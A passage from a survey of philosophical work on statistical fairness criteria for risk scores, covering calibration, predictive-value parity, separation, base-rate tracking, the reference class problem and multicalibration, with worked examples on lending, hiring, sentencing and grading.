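| Loans in South (66% would repay) | 0 of 200 | 222 of 800 |
| Strong applicants who get a loan | 52% | 52% |
| Weak applicants who get a loan | 33% | 33% |

A white applicant from North now has a 58 percent chance of a loan, while a Black applicant who looks the same to the bank is certain to get one. The bank also refuses 333 white applicants from North while lending to 222 Black applicants from South who look riskier to it. Those white applicants can object that the bank is treating people of equal apparent risk unequally because of race. Grant can reply that apparent risk is the wrong comparison because the evidence was already skewed. But the policy reaches equality partly by refusing 48 percent of strong white applicants instead of 11 percent, and this reply does not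 help those who lose their loans.

Another difficulty is that the criterion refers to people's real chances, which an institution may be unable to discover. Grant accepts that procedural fairness is then not fully accessible to the institution. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) likewise distinguishes the recorded outcome from the fact that would morally justify treating two people differently. Its conclusion is less favorable to Grant, since it holds that a requirement of this general kind does not follow from justice.

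Gathering more information is a better remedy where possible. If the bank obtained the financial records, it could lend to every strong applicant and nobody else, which would satisfy both Grant's criterion and sufficiency. Reich recommends gathering data for the same reason. Grant's criterion therefore matters most where nobody can get the data, and complying with it there means treating people differently who look similar on the available evidence.

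### Lippert-Rasmussen's comparison with hiring

Lippert-Rasmussen's objection to calibration in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rests on ordinary views about hiring. In the paper's example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men, because past discrimination kept women from getting experience. A hiring committee judges each applicant correctly 90 percent of the time, whatever their sex.

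| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants judged qualified | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants judged qualified | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 |
| PPV | 84% | 27% |
| FOR | 6% | 0.5% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |

Researchers often test for bias in hiring by sending out identical applications under male and female names. Such an audit would find nothing wrong with this committee. Yet "qualified" means something very different for a man than for a woman, so the verdicts violate sufficiency badly. Lippert-Rasmussen derives a trilemma, three claims that cannot all be true:

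- Lack of calibration is not unfair bias in hiring.
- Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
- Lack of calibration is unfair bias in sentencing.

Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that giving up the claim about hiring has absurd results. Suppose the committee gives men extra points for being men. The men it approves may still be more likely to be qualified than the women it approves, so men could still complain of bias against them. Even if the committee approved all 500 men, 36 percent of them would be qualified, compared with 27 percent of the approved women.

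Lippert-Rasmussen considers several ways sentencing might differ from hiring and finds none that matters. If a computer and a committee reached the same verdict on every applicant, it would be strange if applicants had a complaint against only one of them. It also doesn't seem to matter that courts impose harms while employers hand out benefits, or that courts belong to the state, since a public employer should be no more worried about calibration than a private one. Lippert-Rasmussen admits that this does not prove the two cases are alike, but puts the burden of proof on those who think they differ.

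Lippert-Rasmussen disputes the remaining claim, about sentencing, by adapting Long's argument that people have no complaint about a disparity if it gives them no reason to wish they belonged to another group. An unqualified man whom the committee rejects might complain that a larger share of the approved women than of the approved men are unqualified. But if he had been an unqualified woman, his chance of mistaken approval would still have been 10 percent. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that lack of calibration in sentencing is unfair unless it reflects different base rates. Where it does, adjusting scores to equalize error rates could be fair in principle.

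Lippert-Rasmussen does not recommend that judges adjust COMPAS scores, because preventing crime and keeping the courts legitimate also matter. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* adds that equal error rates may not be the right criterion either. Hellman's measure, the ratio of false positives to false negatives, gives different results for the same committee depending on whether it is calculated from error rates or numbers of people. The ratio of the committee's error rates is equal for men and women, but the committee makes 32 false positives to 18 false negatives among men and 48 to 2 among women. Hellman uses both versions of the ratio without separating them.

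The hiring case is hard for defenders of sufficiency. To equalize the two PPVs, the committee would have to demand stronger applications from women because few women are qualified, which most people would call sex discrimination. But the case gives much less support to adjusting COMPAS. The committee equalizes its error rates by ignoring sex. COMPAS already ignores race, so an audit that changed only a defendant's race would find no bias in it. If a court adjusted the scores to equalize error rates, changing a defendant's race would change the score, and the court would fail the test that the committee passes. Someone who relies on ordinary views about hiring can reject calibration as a universal requirement and still object to different cut-offs for people who differ only in race.

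### Whether a prediction can be unjust

All of these accounts concern how an institution treats people. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that a predictive model can be unjust apart from any decision based on it. They hold that a model is unjust if it could perform better for a systematically disadvantaged group without a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged groups.

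Lazar and Stone argue that researchers and engineers have often treated advantaged people as the normal case, so that everything from medical research to camera sensors works better for them. Software that watches students during online exams, for example, performs worse on darker skin partly because cameras are built around lighter skin. Worse predictions then help perpetuate the disadvantage. Lazar and Stone infer that developers have reason to prioritize disadvantaged groups, both to remedy past injustice and to avoid adding to it. In their view, the injustice is greater when the poor performance comes from an unjust past and when the organization behind the model is powerful, and smaller when the gap is an innocent statistical artifact such as infra-marginality.

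Testing for sufficiency cannot detect this kind of wrong. In Hedden's coin case, the predictor does worse in room B because the coins there really are harder to predict, and Lazar and Stone agree that nobody suffers an injustice. But if the labels in B were close to 0.5 only because nobody had examined those coins properly, the predictions for B could easily be better, even though the scores could still be calibrated in both rooms and the statistics could be exactly the same. Lazar and Stone also think the case begins to look less fair once there are repeated rounds, real benefits and burdens, and a background of injustice. They object that abstract examples remove the features that cause injustice. This objection does not establish PPV parity or equal error rates as universal requirements, but Lazar and Stone hold that principles for actual societies may matter more than universal ones.

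The principle is weak because it gives no verdict until someone chooses a measure of performance. A change to a model can lower its false positive rate for a group and also lower its PPV. Zhang (2022) objects more generally to treating equal accuracy as the foundation of racial fairness in risk assessment, because accuracy is hard to measure and equal accuracy does not guarantee equal justice. Better predictions can even hurt the group they describe, as in Kasy and Abebe's example, where a perfect test of productivity led half of the disadvantaged group to lose their jobs. Lazar and Stone can accept this, since they consider just outcomes and procedures more important than just predictions.

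They nevertheless want to keep predictions separate from decisions. An institution often justifies a decision by pointing to a prediction, and that justification becomes circular if the prediction was judged by the decisions it would lead to. They also fear that engineers who adjust models to produce a just society would bypass democratic politics. They think developers should be responsible for the quality of the predictions and leave the cut-off to whoever has the authority to set it.

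Hellman regards a prediction by itself as a matter of belief, not fairness. Babic and Johnson King look to the decision-maker's concern, as shown in the choice of cut-off. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that where there is structural injustice, algorithms on their own cannot identify which cases are relevantly alike, so an institution's reliance on them is procedurally unjust. Grant is also among those who resist a sharp line between an algorithm and its likely use. A higher false positive rate for Black inmates would not seem unfair to them if being flagged led to helpful services instead of prison.

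Lazar and Stone propose testing a model's performance over the whole range of cut-offs that a reasonable decision-maker might choose. This lets a developer judge the model before anyone has fixed the cut-off, but which cut-offs are reasonable still depends on the use. A cut-off that is reasonable for offering someone drug treatment could be far too low for sending that person to prison.

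## Choosing by context, revising the criterion or treating it as evidence, from 2019

Hedden and Hinsch each look for a criterion that holds in every context. Since 2019, others have tried to avoid choosing a single criterion. Some use a more basic moral principle to pick the right criterion for each context. Others revise the criteria so that they no longer conflict, or treat them only as evidence about fairness.

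### Fair equality of chances

*Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, 2023) starts with a case where sufficiency and separation both seem relevant. A teacher grades papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students, and every paper deserves either an A or a B.

| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 3, of which 2 are right | 300, of which 200 are right |
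| Bs given | 300, of which 200 are right | 3, of which 2 are right |
| A papers that get an A | 2 of 102 (2%) | 200 of 201 (99.5%) |
| B papers that get an A | 1 of 201 (0.5%) | 100 of 102 (98%) |

In each group, two thirds of the As and two thirds of the Bs are correct, so the grades satisfy sufficiency. But a Muslim student with a B paper almost always gets an A, while a Buddhist student with an A paper almost never gets one.

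To decide which comparison matters, Loi and colleagues propose a principle they call fair equality of chances. It has three elements:

- The benefit is the good or harm that the procedure distributes.
- The justifier is whatever makes it just for some people to get more of the benefit than others, such as need or effort.
- The groups are socially salient ones, such as races or religions, and membership in them does not itself justify inequality.

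A procedure satisfies the principle if people with the same justifier can expect the same benefit whatever their group:

E[benefit | justifier = j, group = g] is the same for every group g, at each value of j

Any imperfect procedure treats some equally deserving people unequally. For example, a court may acquit one innocent defendant and convict another. Loi and colleagues consider this unjust to the person convicted, but they count the procedure as unfair only if such bad luck affects one group more than another. They present the principle as necessary but not sufficient for fairness. It also does not specify what justifies a benefit, so a theory of justice has to supply that.

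The statistical criteria follow by substitution. When the benefit is a yes-or-no matter, coded 1 or 0, the expected benefit is simply a probability. If the decision is the benefit and the true outcome justifies it, the principle becomes

P(positive decision | outcome, group) is the same for every group

which is separation. If the outcome is the benefit and the decision justifies it, the principle becomes

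P(outcome | decision, group) is the same for every group

which is sufficiency. In the grading case, the grade is the benefit and the quality of the paper justifies it, so separation applies and the teacher is treating Buddhist students unfairly.

### One case for each criterion

To illustrate separation, Loi and colleagues describe a city that gives families cash to keep children in school. They assume justice requires giving it to exactly those children who would otherwise leave early. The cash is then the benefit, and the fact that a child would leave without it is the justifier.

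Suppose the city's predictions give the same results as the worked example. In group X, 75 percent of the children who would leave school get the cash, compared with 50 percent in group Y, so the procedure is unfair to Y. The city could correct this by giving Y both of X's error rates, but only 49 percent of the recipients in Y would then need the money, compared with 60 percent in X. If the children in X are Black and those in Y are white, the correction mostly sends more money to white children who would have stayed in school anyway. Loi and colleagues admit that this kind of result is counterintuitive, but they think every violation of separation or sufficiency is counterintuitive to some extent.

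Their example for sufficiency is a company that lets amateurs drive on a Formula 1 track. After watching clients drive for ten hours, the company estimates their risk of a fatal crash and advises them whether to race. Loi and colleagues assume that survival is the only benefit that counts, that everyone advised to race has an equal claim to survive, and that people who race despite a warning have no such claim. This makes the advice the justifier. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the men advised to race dies, compared with one in 200 of the women. The same advice exposes women to five times the risk, so it is unfair to them. The number of capable drivers of each sex whom the company turned away is irrelevant, because the assumed theory of justice gives no weight to the enjoyment of racing.

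The assumption about warnings simplifies a view of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Loi and colleagues call the resulting theory "somewhat unusual" and say they chose it to show that sufficiency can follow from their principle. The theory arguably supports only PPV parity. If people who ignored a warning have no claim to survive, the only clear reason their chances should be equal across groups is that the principle applies at every value of the justifier.

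Insurance is a more realistic case, which Loi and Joachim Baumann have defended elsewhere. A customer who pays a higher premium arguably deserves more from the insurer, so people who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims, whatever their group.

In most familiar disputes, the decision does not seem able to justify anything. A bank's refusal, for example, doesn't make an applicant less deserving. Loi and colleagues allow that their principle, fair equality of chances, may usually support neither separation nor sufficiency, and pretrial detention could be an example. ProPublica's complaint fits the assumption that release is the benefit and that not reoffending justifies it, which leads to separation. But someone could hold that a low risk at the time of the decision justifies release instead. On that view, a court that applies one cut-off to accurate risk estimates treats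 people with the same risk alike, so it satisfies fair equality of chances even if its decisions violate both separation and sufficiency.

### Deriving PPV parity from distributive justice

An earlier paper by Heidari, Loi and two colleagues, *A Moral Framework for Understanding Fair ML through Economic Models of Equality of Opportunity* (2019), linked equal predictive value to luck egalitarianism, the view that inequality is unjust when it results from circumstances people did not choose. The paper distinguishes the benefit that a person's effort accounts for from the benefit the person receives. Equal predictive value follows if people are accountable for what the algorithm predicts about them.

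This is hard to reconcile with luck egalitarianism, because predictions often reflect circumstances people did not choose. The bank that scored applicants by neighborhood satisfied PPV parity, even though many people have little choice about where they live. Fair equality of chances avoids this problem by leaving open what justifies a benefit.

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, derive PPV parity from a choice of whose benefits to compare. Suppose a positive decision is worth *a* to people who have the outcome and *b* to people who do not. The average benefit among those who receive the decision is

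PPV × a + (1 − PPV) × b = b + (a − b) × PPV

If *a* and *b* differ but each is the same in every group, this average is equal across groups exactly when PPV is equal. PPV parity therefore means equal average benefit among the people selected. The same comparison among the people not selected leads to FOR parity, and both comparisons together lead to sufficiency.

For example, suppose that a loan is worth $1,000 to a borrower who repays and costs a borrower who defaults $2,000. A group with a PPV of 90 percent gains $700 per borrower on average, and a group with a PPV of 80 percent gains $400. Now suppose that both groups have a PPV of 90 percent, but that default costs members of one group $4,000 because they have fewer savings. That group gains $500 per borrower while the other gains $700, so PPV parity no longer gives the groups equal benefits. Both comparisons leave out everyone the bank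 refused.

Baumann and colleagues also question whether equality is the right goal. They describe a cancer drug with possible side effects. Over the next year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life. A treated patient loses nothing if there are no side effects and 0.8 years if there are, so treatment is worthwhile for anyone with a better than even chance of avoiding side effects. They use the example to criticize equal selection rates, but it is also an argument against PPV parity.

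Suppose every treated patient in the majority group has a 90 percent chance of avoiding side effects, while in the minority group half of the treated patients have a 90 percent chance and half have a 70 percent chance. PPV is 90 percent in the majority and 80 percent in the minority. The hospital could equalize the two by refusing to treat the minority patients with a 70 percent chance, but their expected loss would rise from 0.24 to 0.4 years and nobody would gain. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection to equality. Baumann and colleagues allow for other goals, such as the maximin principle, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which favors whichever policy is best for the worst-off group.

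In 2024, three of the same four researchers, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, argued in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that the field had linked fairness criteria to egalitarianism too loosely, and cited the 2019 paper as one example. Egalitarianism, like most theories of distributive justice, is about individuals, whereas the statistical criteria compare averages over groups. A bank that decides on loans by tossing a coin treats the groups equally, but it does not distribute loans justly among individuals. Conversely, a teacher could give a B to all the students who deserve one except the few who belong to a small minority, who get a C. The grades would be close to the ideal, but all the mistakes would hurt one group.

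Hertweck and colleagues conclude that fairness criteria measure how departures from a just distribution are spread across groups. An institution must first decide what a just distribution would be, then separately check how close it comes. Kasy and Abebe complain that PPV parity does not limit inequality within groups. The conclusion of Hertweck and colleagues suggests that such limits should come from a theory of justice, which an institution leaves out if it checks only for parity.

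### Comparing matched people

Groups may differ in many ways besides race, and the usual criteria compare them as wholes. Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, uses matching, a technique from research on cause and effect, to compare only members of each group who are alike in other relevant respects. If M is the matched population, the revised criteria are:

- Matched equalized odds: P(decision | outcome, group) within M is the same for every group.
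- Matched predictive parity: P(outcome | decision, group) within M is the same for every group.

The two criteria are compatible if group membership makes no difference to the outcome among people who are alike in those respects, because the matched groups then have equal base rates. In the worked example, suppose defendants with long criminal records score 0.6 and those with short records score 0.2. Pairing as many members of X as possible with members of Y who have the same kind of record leaves 250 people with long records and 500 with short records in each group. PPV is still 0.6 and FOR is still 0.2, but the false positive rate is now 20 percent and the false negative rate 40 percent in both groups, so the decisions satisfy both revised criteria.

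The verdict depends on which characteristics an auditor uses for matching. The table uses the redlining example again and shows what share of applicants the bank refuses among those who would repay a loan.

| | No matching: white, Black | Matched on financial record: white, Black | Matched on record and neighborhood: white, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank scores by neighborhood | 17%, 76% | 19%, 73% | 45%, 45% |
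| Bank scores by record | 18%, 38% | 24%, 24% | 27%, 27% |

Matching on financial records works well here because the disparity disappears if the bank lends by record but remains if it lends by neighborhood. But if the bank persuades the auditor to match on neighborhood too, redlining also passes the audit. An auditor with full information would refuse, because neighborhood makes no difference to repayment in this example once the financial record is known. In real data, neighborhood may well predict repayment even among people with similar records, which would give the bank a better case for matching on it.

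The main objection is that race may be impossible to separate from the characteristics used for matching. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, matching defendants on arrests will pair Black defendants with white defendants who have committed more crimes. The comparison then treats an effect of discrimination as a legitimate difference. But an auditor who excludes everything race may affect, including schooling, income and address, has little left to match on. Matching also gives no result when the groups do not overlap, as in Hedden's coin case, where no coin in one room has a counterpart in the other.

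Beigang gives the example of an algorithm that is biased against young people and has a higher false positive rate for one ethnic group only because more of its members are young. Beigang considers this algorithm fair to the ethnic group. Loi and colleagues think it is unfair to the group, even though the bias concerns age, if the link between age and ethnicity is a lasting feature of the society.

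A prediction that passes these tests may still lead to an unjust decision. Beigang (2022) argued in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* that predictions should avoid systematic errors about particular groups, while decisions must also satisfy principles of distributive justice.

### Base-rate tracking

In 2022 the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a criterion called base-rate tracking. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. In other words,

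average score − base rate

must be the same for every group. The idea is that an algorithm should rate one group as riskier than another only to the extent that it really is.

A group-calibrated score always satisfies base-rate tracking. In the worked example, the average scores equal the base rates, 0.4 in X and 0.3 in Y. Halving every score preserves sufficiency but lowers the averages to 0.2 and 0.15. The averages then differ by only 0.05, while the base rates still differ by 0.1, so base-rate tracking fails.

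Base-rate tracking barely restricts how an algorithm scores individuals. Suppose the algorithm swaps the scores in X, giving 0.2 to the 500 riskier people and 0.6 to the other 500. X's average stays at 0.4, so the criterion still holds. But now 20 percent of the people who score 0.6 in X reoffend, compared with 60 percent in Y.

*Reevaluating COMPAS* used four measures of how far COMPAS departs from base-rate tracking and found significant deviations. Any such result depends on how one converts the 1-to-10 scores into probabilities, because a change of scale can create or remove a violation. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva has since connected base-rate tracking to individual fairness, which requires algorithms to treat similar individuals similarly.

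Grant objects that a violation may be harmless. Suppose a credit-scoring algorithm overstates the risk of default for some Black applicants, but only for those safe enough to get their loans anyway. Average scores no longer track base rates, yet the error affects no one's loan.

Base-rate tracking also does not avoid the conflict with separation. As in the proof of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, let x be the average score of people without the outcome, y the average score of people with it, and p the base rate. The average score minus the base rate is then

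(1 − p)x + py − p = x − p(1 − y + x)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the groups can have the same result only if 1 − y + x is zero, which again requires perfect prediction.

### Spanning

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, assume for the sake of argument that fairness requires equalized odds, then ask how much of calibration can be kept alongside it. They propose a condition called Spanning, which every group must meet:

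lowest score in the group ≤ base rate ≤ highest score in the group

If 25 percent of a group reoffend and everyone in it scores above 0.25, the algorithm overstates the group's risk and violates Spanning. Every group-calibrated score satisfies Spanning, because its average within each group equals that group's base rate.

Nielsen and Stewart prove with small examples that Spanning is compatible with equalized odds. In one, each group has three members, and one person in the first group and two in the second have the outcome. Everyone with the outcome scores 2/3 and everyone without it scores 1/3. The base rates, 1/3 and 2/3, are within the range of scores, and people with the same outcome have the same score in both groups. But this score perfectly separates people with the outcome from people without it, so replacing 2/3 with 1 and 1/3 with 0 would make it a perfect prediction. A more useful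 example has yes-or-no predictions that miss half of the people with the outcome in each group.

For yes-or-no decisions coded as 1 and 0, however, any group with at least one positive and one negative decision satisfies Spanning, since every base rate lies between 0 and 1. Nielsen and Stewart consider the worry that a developer could comply by giving one member of each group a 0 and another a 1. They reply that this might make the error rates unequal, and that nobody can guarantee both conditions without knowing the outcomes.

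That is true of exact equality, but random decisions come close in large groups. If a court flags half of each group by lottery, it will flag about half of those who would reoffend and about half of those who would not. It then roughly satisfies both equalized odds and Spanning, although the flags carry no information. In the worked example, PPV would be about 40 percent in X and 30 percent in Y. Nielsen and Stewart do not claim that the two conditions are sufficient for fairness.

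They also defend Spanning by considering what it would require if it had to hold for every possible group, including groups of one. In a group of one, the base rate is either 0 or 1 and the lowest and highest scores are the same, so the score would have to match the outcome exactly. Sufficiency is less demanding in this respect, because it could hold for every possible group even if every reoffender scored 0 and everyone else scored 1. But Spanning does not preserve what Hedden valued in calibration, because the same score can be much stronger evidence of the outcome in one group than in another.

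### Fairness criteria as evidence

Fleisher argues in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that none of these criteria is a condition of fairness, because counterexamples are too easy to construct. In one, a city has to decide which houses to treat for lead paint, a poison risk to children. Treatment is cheap compared with the harm, so the city gives every house the maximum score and treats them all. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint in their houses, so the same score corresponds to a higher risk for them. The scores violate calibration and base-rate tracking, and the decisions violate PPV parity, but nobody has a reasonable complaint.

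Fleisher also rejects the view that each criterion is a condition of fairness in its own context. In a variation on the school case, the cash program deliberately favors Black children to redress past injustice. This violates separation, but Fleisher considers it fair. Loi and colleagues could reply that the program now rests on a different view of what justifies the cash, so their principle no longer leads to separation. Fleisher thinks adding ever finer distinctions between contexts is ad hoc. But the distinction seems natural here, since supporters of redress presumably think past injustice affects who has a claim to the money.

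Fleisher proposes instead that violating a criterion can be evidence that a system is unfair, and satisfying one can be evidence that it is fair. Hellman had already treated unequal error ratios as a sign of unfairness rather than proof, and Fleisher extends this idea to all the criteria. Fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, although an innocent person may leave them and a murderer may wear gloves. Fairness criteria can likewise be useful despite exceptions.

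Fleisher assumes that the strength of evidence depends on how probable it would be if the hypothesis were true. Fleisher's own examples mainly concern calibration and false positive rates, but Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating probabilities, applies the idea to a gap in PPV:

odds of unfairness after finding a gap = odds before × P(gap | unfair) / P(gap | fair)

Suppose 80 percent of police departments that apply a lower cut-off to one group have a noticeable gap in hit rates. If only 20 percent of fair departments have such a gap, finding one multiplies the odds of bias by four. But if the groups' risks are distributed differently, perhaps 70 percent of fair departments also have a gap. Finding one then raises the odds by only a seventh.

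Unequal PPV is therefore strong evidence of different cut-offs when the groups have similar distributions of risk, because using the same cut-off would then produce nearly equal PPVs. The evidence is weaker when the outcome is badly measured or the sample is small. Other information can also change its significance. In Raleigh, for example, the hit rates suggested bias against white drivers. Fleisher would say that the threshold test's estimates of drivers' risk undercut this evidence, while the test's estimated cut-offs are separate evidence that may outweigh it.

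Equal PPV is often weak evidence of fairness, as the redlining example showed. It is especially weak when someone has adjusted the system to pass the test, which Fleisher calls news management. In Simoiu and colleagues' example, where a single cut-off produced hit rates of 75 percent for white drivers and 50 percent for Black drivers, officers could equalize the rates by searching more white drivers. For every 100 they already search, they would need to add about 51 with a 1 percent chance of carrying contraband, and no Black driver would be better off. Fleisher is therefore more cautious about using these criteria as constraints when training a model than about using them to audit one.

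Fleisher applies the account less convincingly to COMPAS, arguing that unequal false positive rates may outweigh the evidence from calibration because wrongful detention raises a more important question of justice. But the importance of a question is different from the strength of the evidence. Even a completely fair tool would probably have unequal false positive rates when base rates differ, so by Fleisher's own standard the disparity is weak evidence about the tool. It is better evidence of injustice in the conditions that produced the different base rates, as Fleisher also argues.

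Unequal rates may also be part of what makes a system unfair, rather than just a sign of it. Fleisher rejects this view because fair and unfair processes can produce the same rates. Loi and colleagues would disagree, since they consider unequal chances among equally deserving people unfair in themselves.

An auditor still needs some theory of fairness to judge how often a fair system would have unequal PPVs. By Hinsch's definition, a fair system would never have substantially unequal predictive values, because a system that has them discriminates. For Hedden, a fair system could have unequal PPVs whenever one group is easier to predict than another.

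## Whether a calibrated score means the same for everyone, 2018 to 2025

Hedden thinks a score should be equally good evidence of the outcome whichever group a person belongs to. Supporters and critics of calibration often say, more simply, that if scores are calibrated by race, an 8 "means the same thing" for a Black defendant as for a white one. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration cannot guarantee this, because every defendant belongs to many groups besides their racial group.

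### One person, many groups

An insurer estimates Alice's chance of dying next year by counting deaths among people like her. But Alice may be a 65-year-old teacher who smokes, and 65-year-olds, teachers and smokers have different death rates. A group of people exactly like Alice would contain only Alice, and the insurer can't calculate a death rate from one person living through the year once. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the reference class problem, and they have discussed it since the nineteenth century.

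Calibrated scores also have this problem. Suppose 400 people in groups X and Y receive a score of 0.5. The table shows how many of them have the outcome.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Group Y | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The score is calibrated for X and Y, and for men and women, because half the people in each of these groups have the outcome. Yet it is off by 20 percentage points for every combination of group and sex. A man in X and a man in Y receive the same score, but the outcome is more than twice as common among men in X.

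Further information can change the estimate again. Suppose 50 of the women in Y have jobs and 50 don't, and the outcome occurs for 25 of those with jobs and 45 of those without. Someone who learns that a woman in Y has a job should lower the estimate from 70 percent back to 50 percent.

### Hu's argument

Defenses of calibration often take the point of view of a judge who wants to know from a score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Calibration by race establishes the average reoffending rate among Black defendants and among white defendants with that score, but not how likely any one of them is to reoffend. To apply the average to a particular defendant, the judge has to assume that race is the right reference class for that person. Hu finds that defenders of calibration make this assumption without arguing for it.

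Hu also thinks the assumption is very likely false. If race were the right class for everyone, then once the judge knew a defendant's score and race, nothing else about the defendant, such as being over 65 or having a disability, could change the estimate. The assumption also has to hold for every defendant, because the judge is supposed to be able to compare any two scores.

The argument would still fail if there were a reliable method for finding each person's reference class. A judge with such a method could use the outcome rate in the right class and would not need calibration to guard against misreading the score.

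A defender might reply that calibration only concerns averages. Hu accepts that calibrated scores mean the same on average for each race, but considers this "cold comfort" to the individuals being scored. Hedden's concern goes beyond averages to whether individuals are treated unfairly because of their group membership. Hu answers that an algorithm usually combines many features without first classifying someone as a woman or as Black. People whose scores are too high belong to many of the same groups, and one cannot tell from the statistics alone which group membership is the reason. That takes other facts, such as a shortage of data about one group.

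### Why only perfect predictors escape

Hu argues that a score means the same for everyone only if it is calibrated within every group each person belongs to. Only a perfect predictor can achieve this. If a score makes mistakes, one can group together the people it was wrong about, and the scores in that group will not match the outcomes. In the table, for example, the 200 people who have the outcome form a group with an outcome rate of 100 percent but a score of 0.5.

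Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, proves the same result and shows that allowing small errors barely weakens it. If a score can be off by no more than five percentage points in any possible group, everyone with the outcome must score at least 0.95 and everyone without it at most 0.05.

These proofs rely on groups that nobody could have identified in advance. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) imagine a forecaster who gives each of ten days an 80 percent chance of rain. It rains on eight of them. The forecast was badly wrong about the two dry days, but nothing distinguished them beforehand, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect accuracy for a group that nobody could identify until afterward.

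They therefore compare scores with people's underlying chances instead of actual outcomes. By that standard, a predictor that gave everyone their true chance would be calibrated for every group, including groups of one, even though it could not foresee the outcomes. This weakens Hu's claim that only perfect prediction is enough, but it does not help a court much, because nobody can observe a defendant's true chance of reoffending, just as the insurer cannot observe Alice's chance of dying.

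### Other statistics and simple cases

Hu extends the argument to every attempt to infer fairness to individuals from group statistics. Hu's main example is Eva's base-rate tracking. Eva describes an algorithm that scores drivers only by credit rating. The four groups in the table are the same size.

| Drivers | Score | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |
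| Old, good credit | 5% | 2.5% |
| Old, bad credit | 10% | 5% |

The scores are not calibrated by age, since a score of 5 percent corresponds to a higher risk for the young than for the old. But both age groups have an average score of 7.5 percent and an average risk of 3.75 percent, so base-rate tracking holds. Eva considers the algorithm fair to both groups because its errors cancel out.

Hu replies that the algorithm's leniency toward old drivers with bad credit does not help an old driver with good credit, who gets the same score as a riskier young driver. Hu also thinks the algorithm is unfair to young drivers, because bad credit doubles their scores even though it is unrelated to their risk.

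Eva motivates base-rate tracking by saying that it is unfair to treat white loan applicants as much safer than Black applicants if the two groups' default rates are similar. Hu agrees that it is unfair to treat two individuals differently if they have similar chances of defaulting. But similar default rates for the two groups do not show that a particular white applicant and a particular Black applicant have similar chances.

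By the same reasoning, error rates and predictive values do not give an individual's risk. For instance, COMPAS's false positive rate for Black defendants may be very different from the chance that it would wrongly flag a 60-year-old Black woman with no criminal record.

Hu traces the oversight partly to philosophers' reliance on simple invented cases. People in these cases have only one or two features, such as a room or a course section, so there is hardly any question of which group to use. Scoring drivers by credit alone may look acceptable in a table with no other information about them. A real insurer would have many other facts and could probably find some that predict accidents among the young. Hu also uses invented cases and does not reject the method.

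This criticism does not affect Hedden's use of the coin case as a counterexample to PPV parity. Hedden stipulates that the labels give the coins' true chances, which settles the reference class problem, and a counterexample can legitimately include such a stipulation. The criticism matters more when someone infers from such a case that calibration by race protects real defendants, because no label records their true chances.

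### Calibrating for many groups at once

If calibration for a few broad groups is too weak a requirement, one response is to require it for many more groups. Stewart connects this with a lawsuit that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used to introduce the term "intersectionality". General Motors hired no Black women before 1964. In a later recession it laid off workers by seniority, and every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. When five Black women sued, the court refused to consider race and sex together, and noted that the company had employed women before 1964.

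A score can be calibrated for Black people and for women but miscalibrated for Black women. However, a score that is calibrated for every combination of race and sex is also calibrated for each race and for each sex.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed this idea into multicalibration. It starts with a collection of groups, which may overlap and need not involve race or sex. A score is multicalibrated if, for every group S in the collection and every score v,

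|P(outcome | score = v, member of S) − v| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. The definition allows exceptions for at most a share α of each group. The collection could include, say, every sufficiently large group that some combination of four recorded characteristics defines. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics, there are 77,520 such combinations.

Multicalibration is partly meant to prevent lenders from giving everyone in a disadvantaged group the same calibrated but low score. If the group's reliable borrowers can be identified from the data, multicalibration requires accurate scores for them too.

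The algorithm for achieving it is simple:

1. Start with any score, such as 0.5 for everyone.
2. For each group in the collection, take the members with roughly the same score and compare that score with their outcome rate.
3. If the difference is larger than the tolerance, shift the scores of all these people by that difference.
4. Repeat until no group needs correcting.

In the table of 400 people, the algorithm finds no calibration error for X, Y, men or women as a whole. It then raises the scores of the men in X from 0.5 to 0.7. This upsets calibration for the overlapping group of all men, because the only men who still score 0.5 are those in Y, of whom 30 percent have the outcome, so the algorithm has to keep checking. After four corrections, the men in X and the women in Y score 0.7 and everyone else scores 0.3.

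The process has to end because every correction makes the score more accurate. Leaving aside sampling error,

reduction in mean squared error = (size of the shift)² × share of people whose scores shift

Each correction in the example shifts a quarter of the scores by 0.2, which reduces the error by 0.01, so the four corrections reduce it from 0.25 to 0.21. If every correction shifts the scores of at least 1 percent of people by at least 0.1, there can be at most 2,500 corrections, because by then an error of 0.25 would have fallen to zero. An institution can also apply the procedure to a score it already uses with almost no loss of accuracy and often a gain, whereas adjusting scores to equalize error rates often makes them less accurate.

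### Limits of data and of the collection

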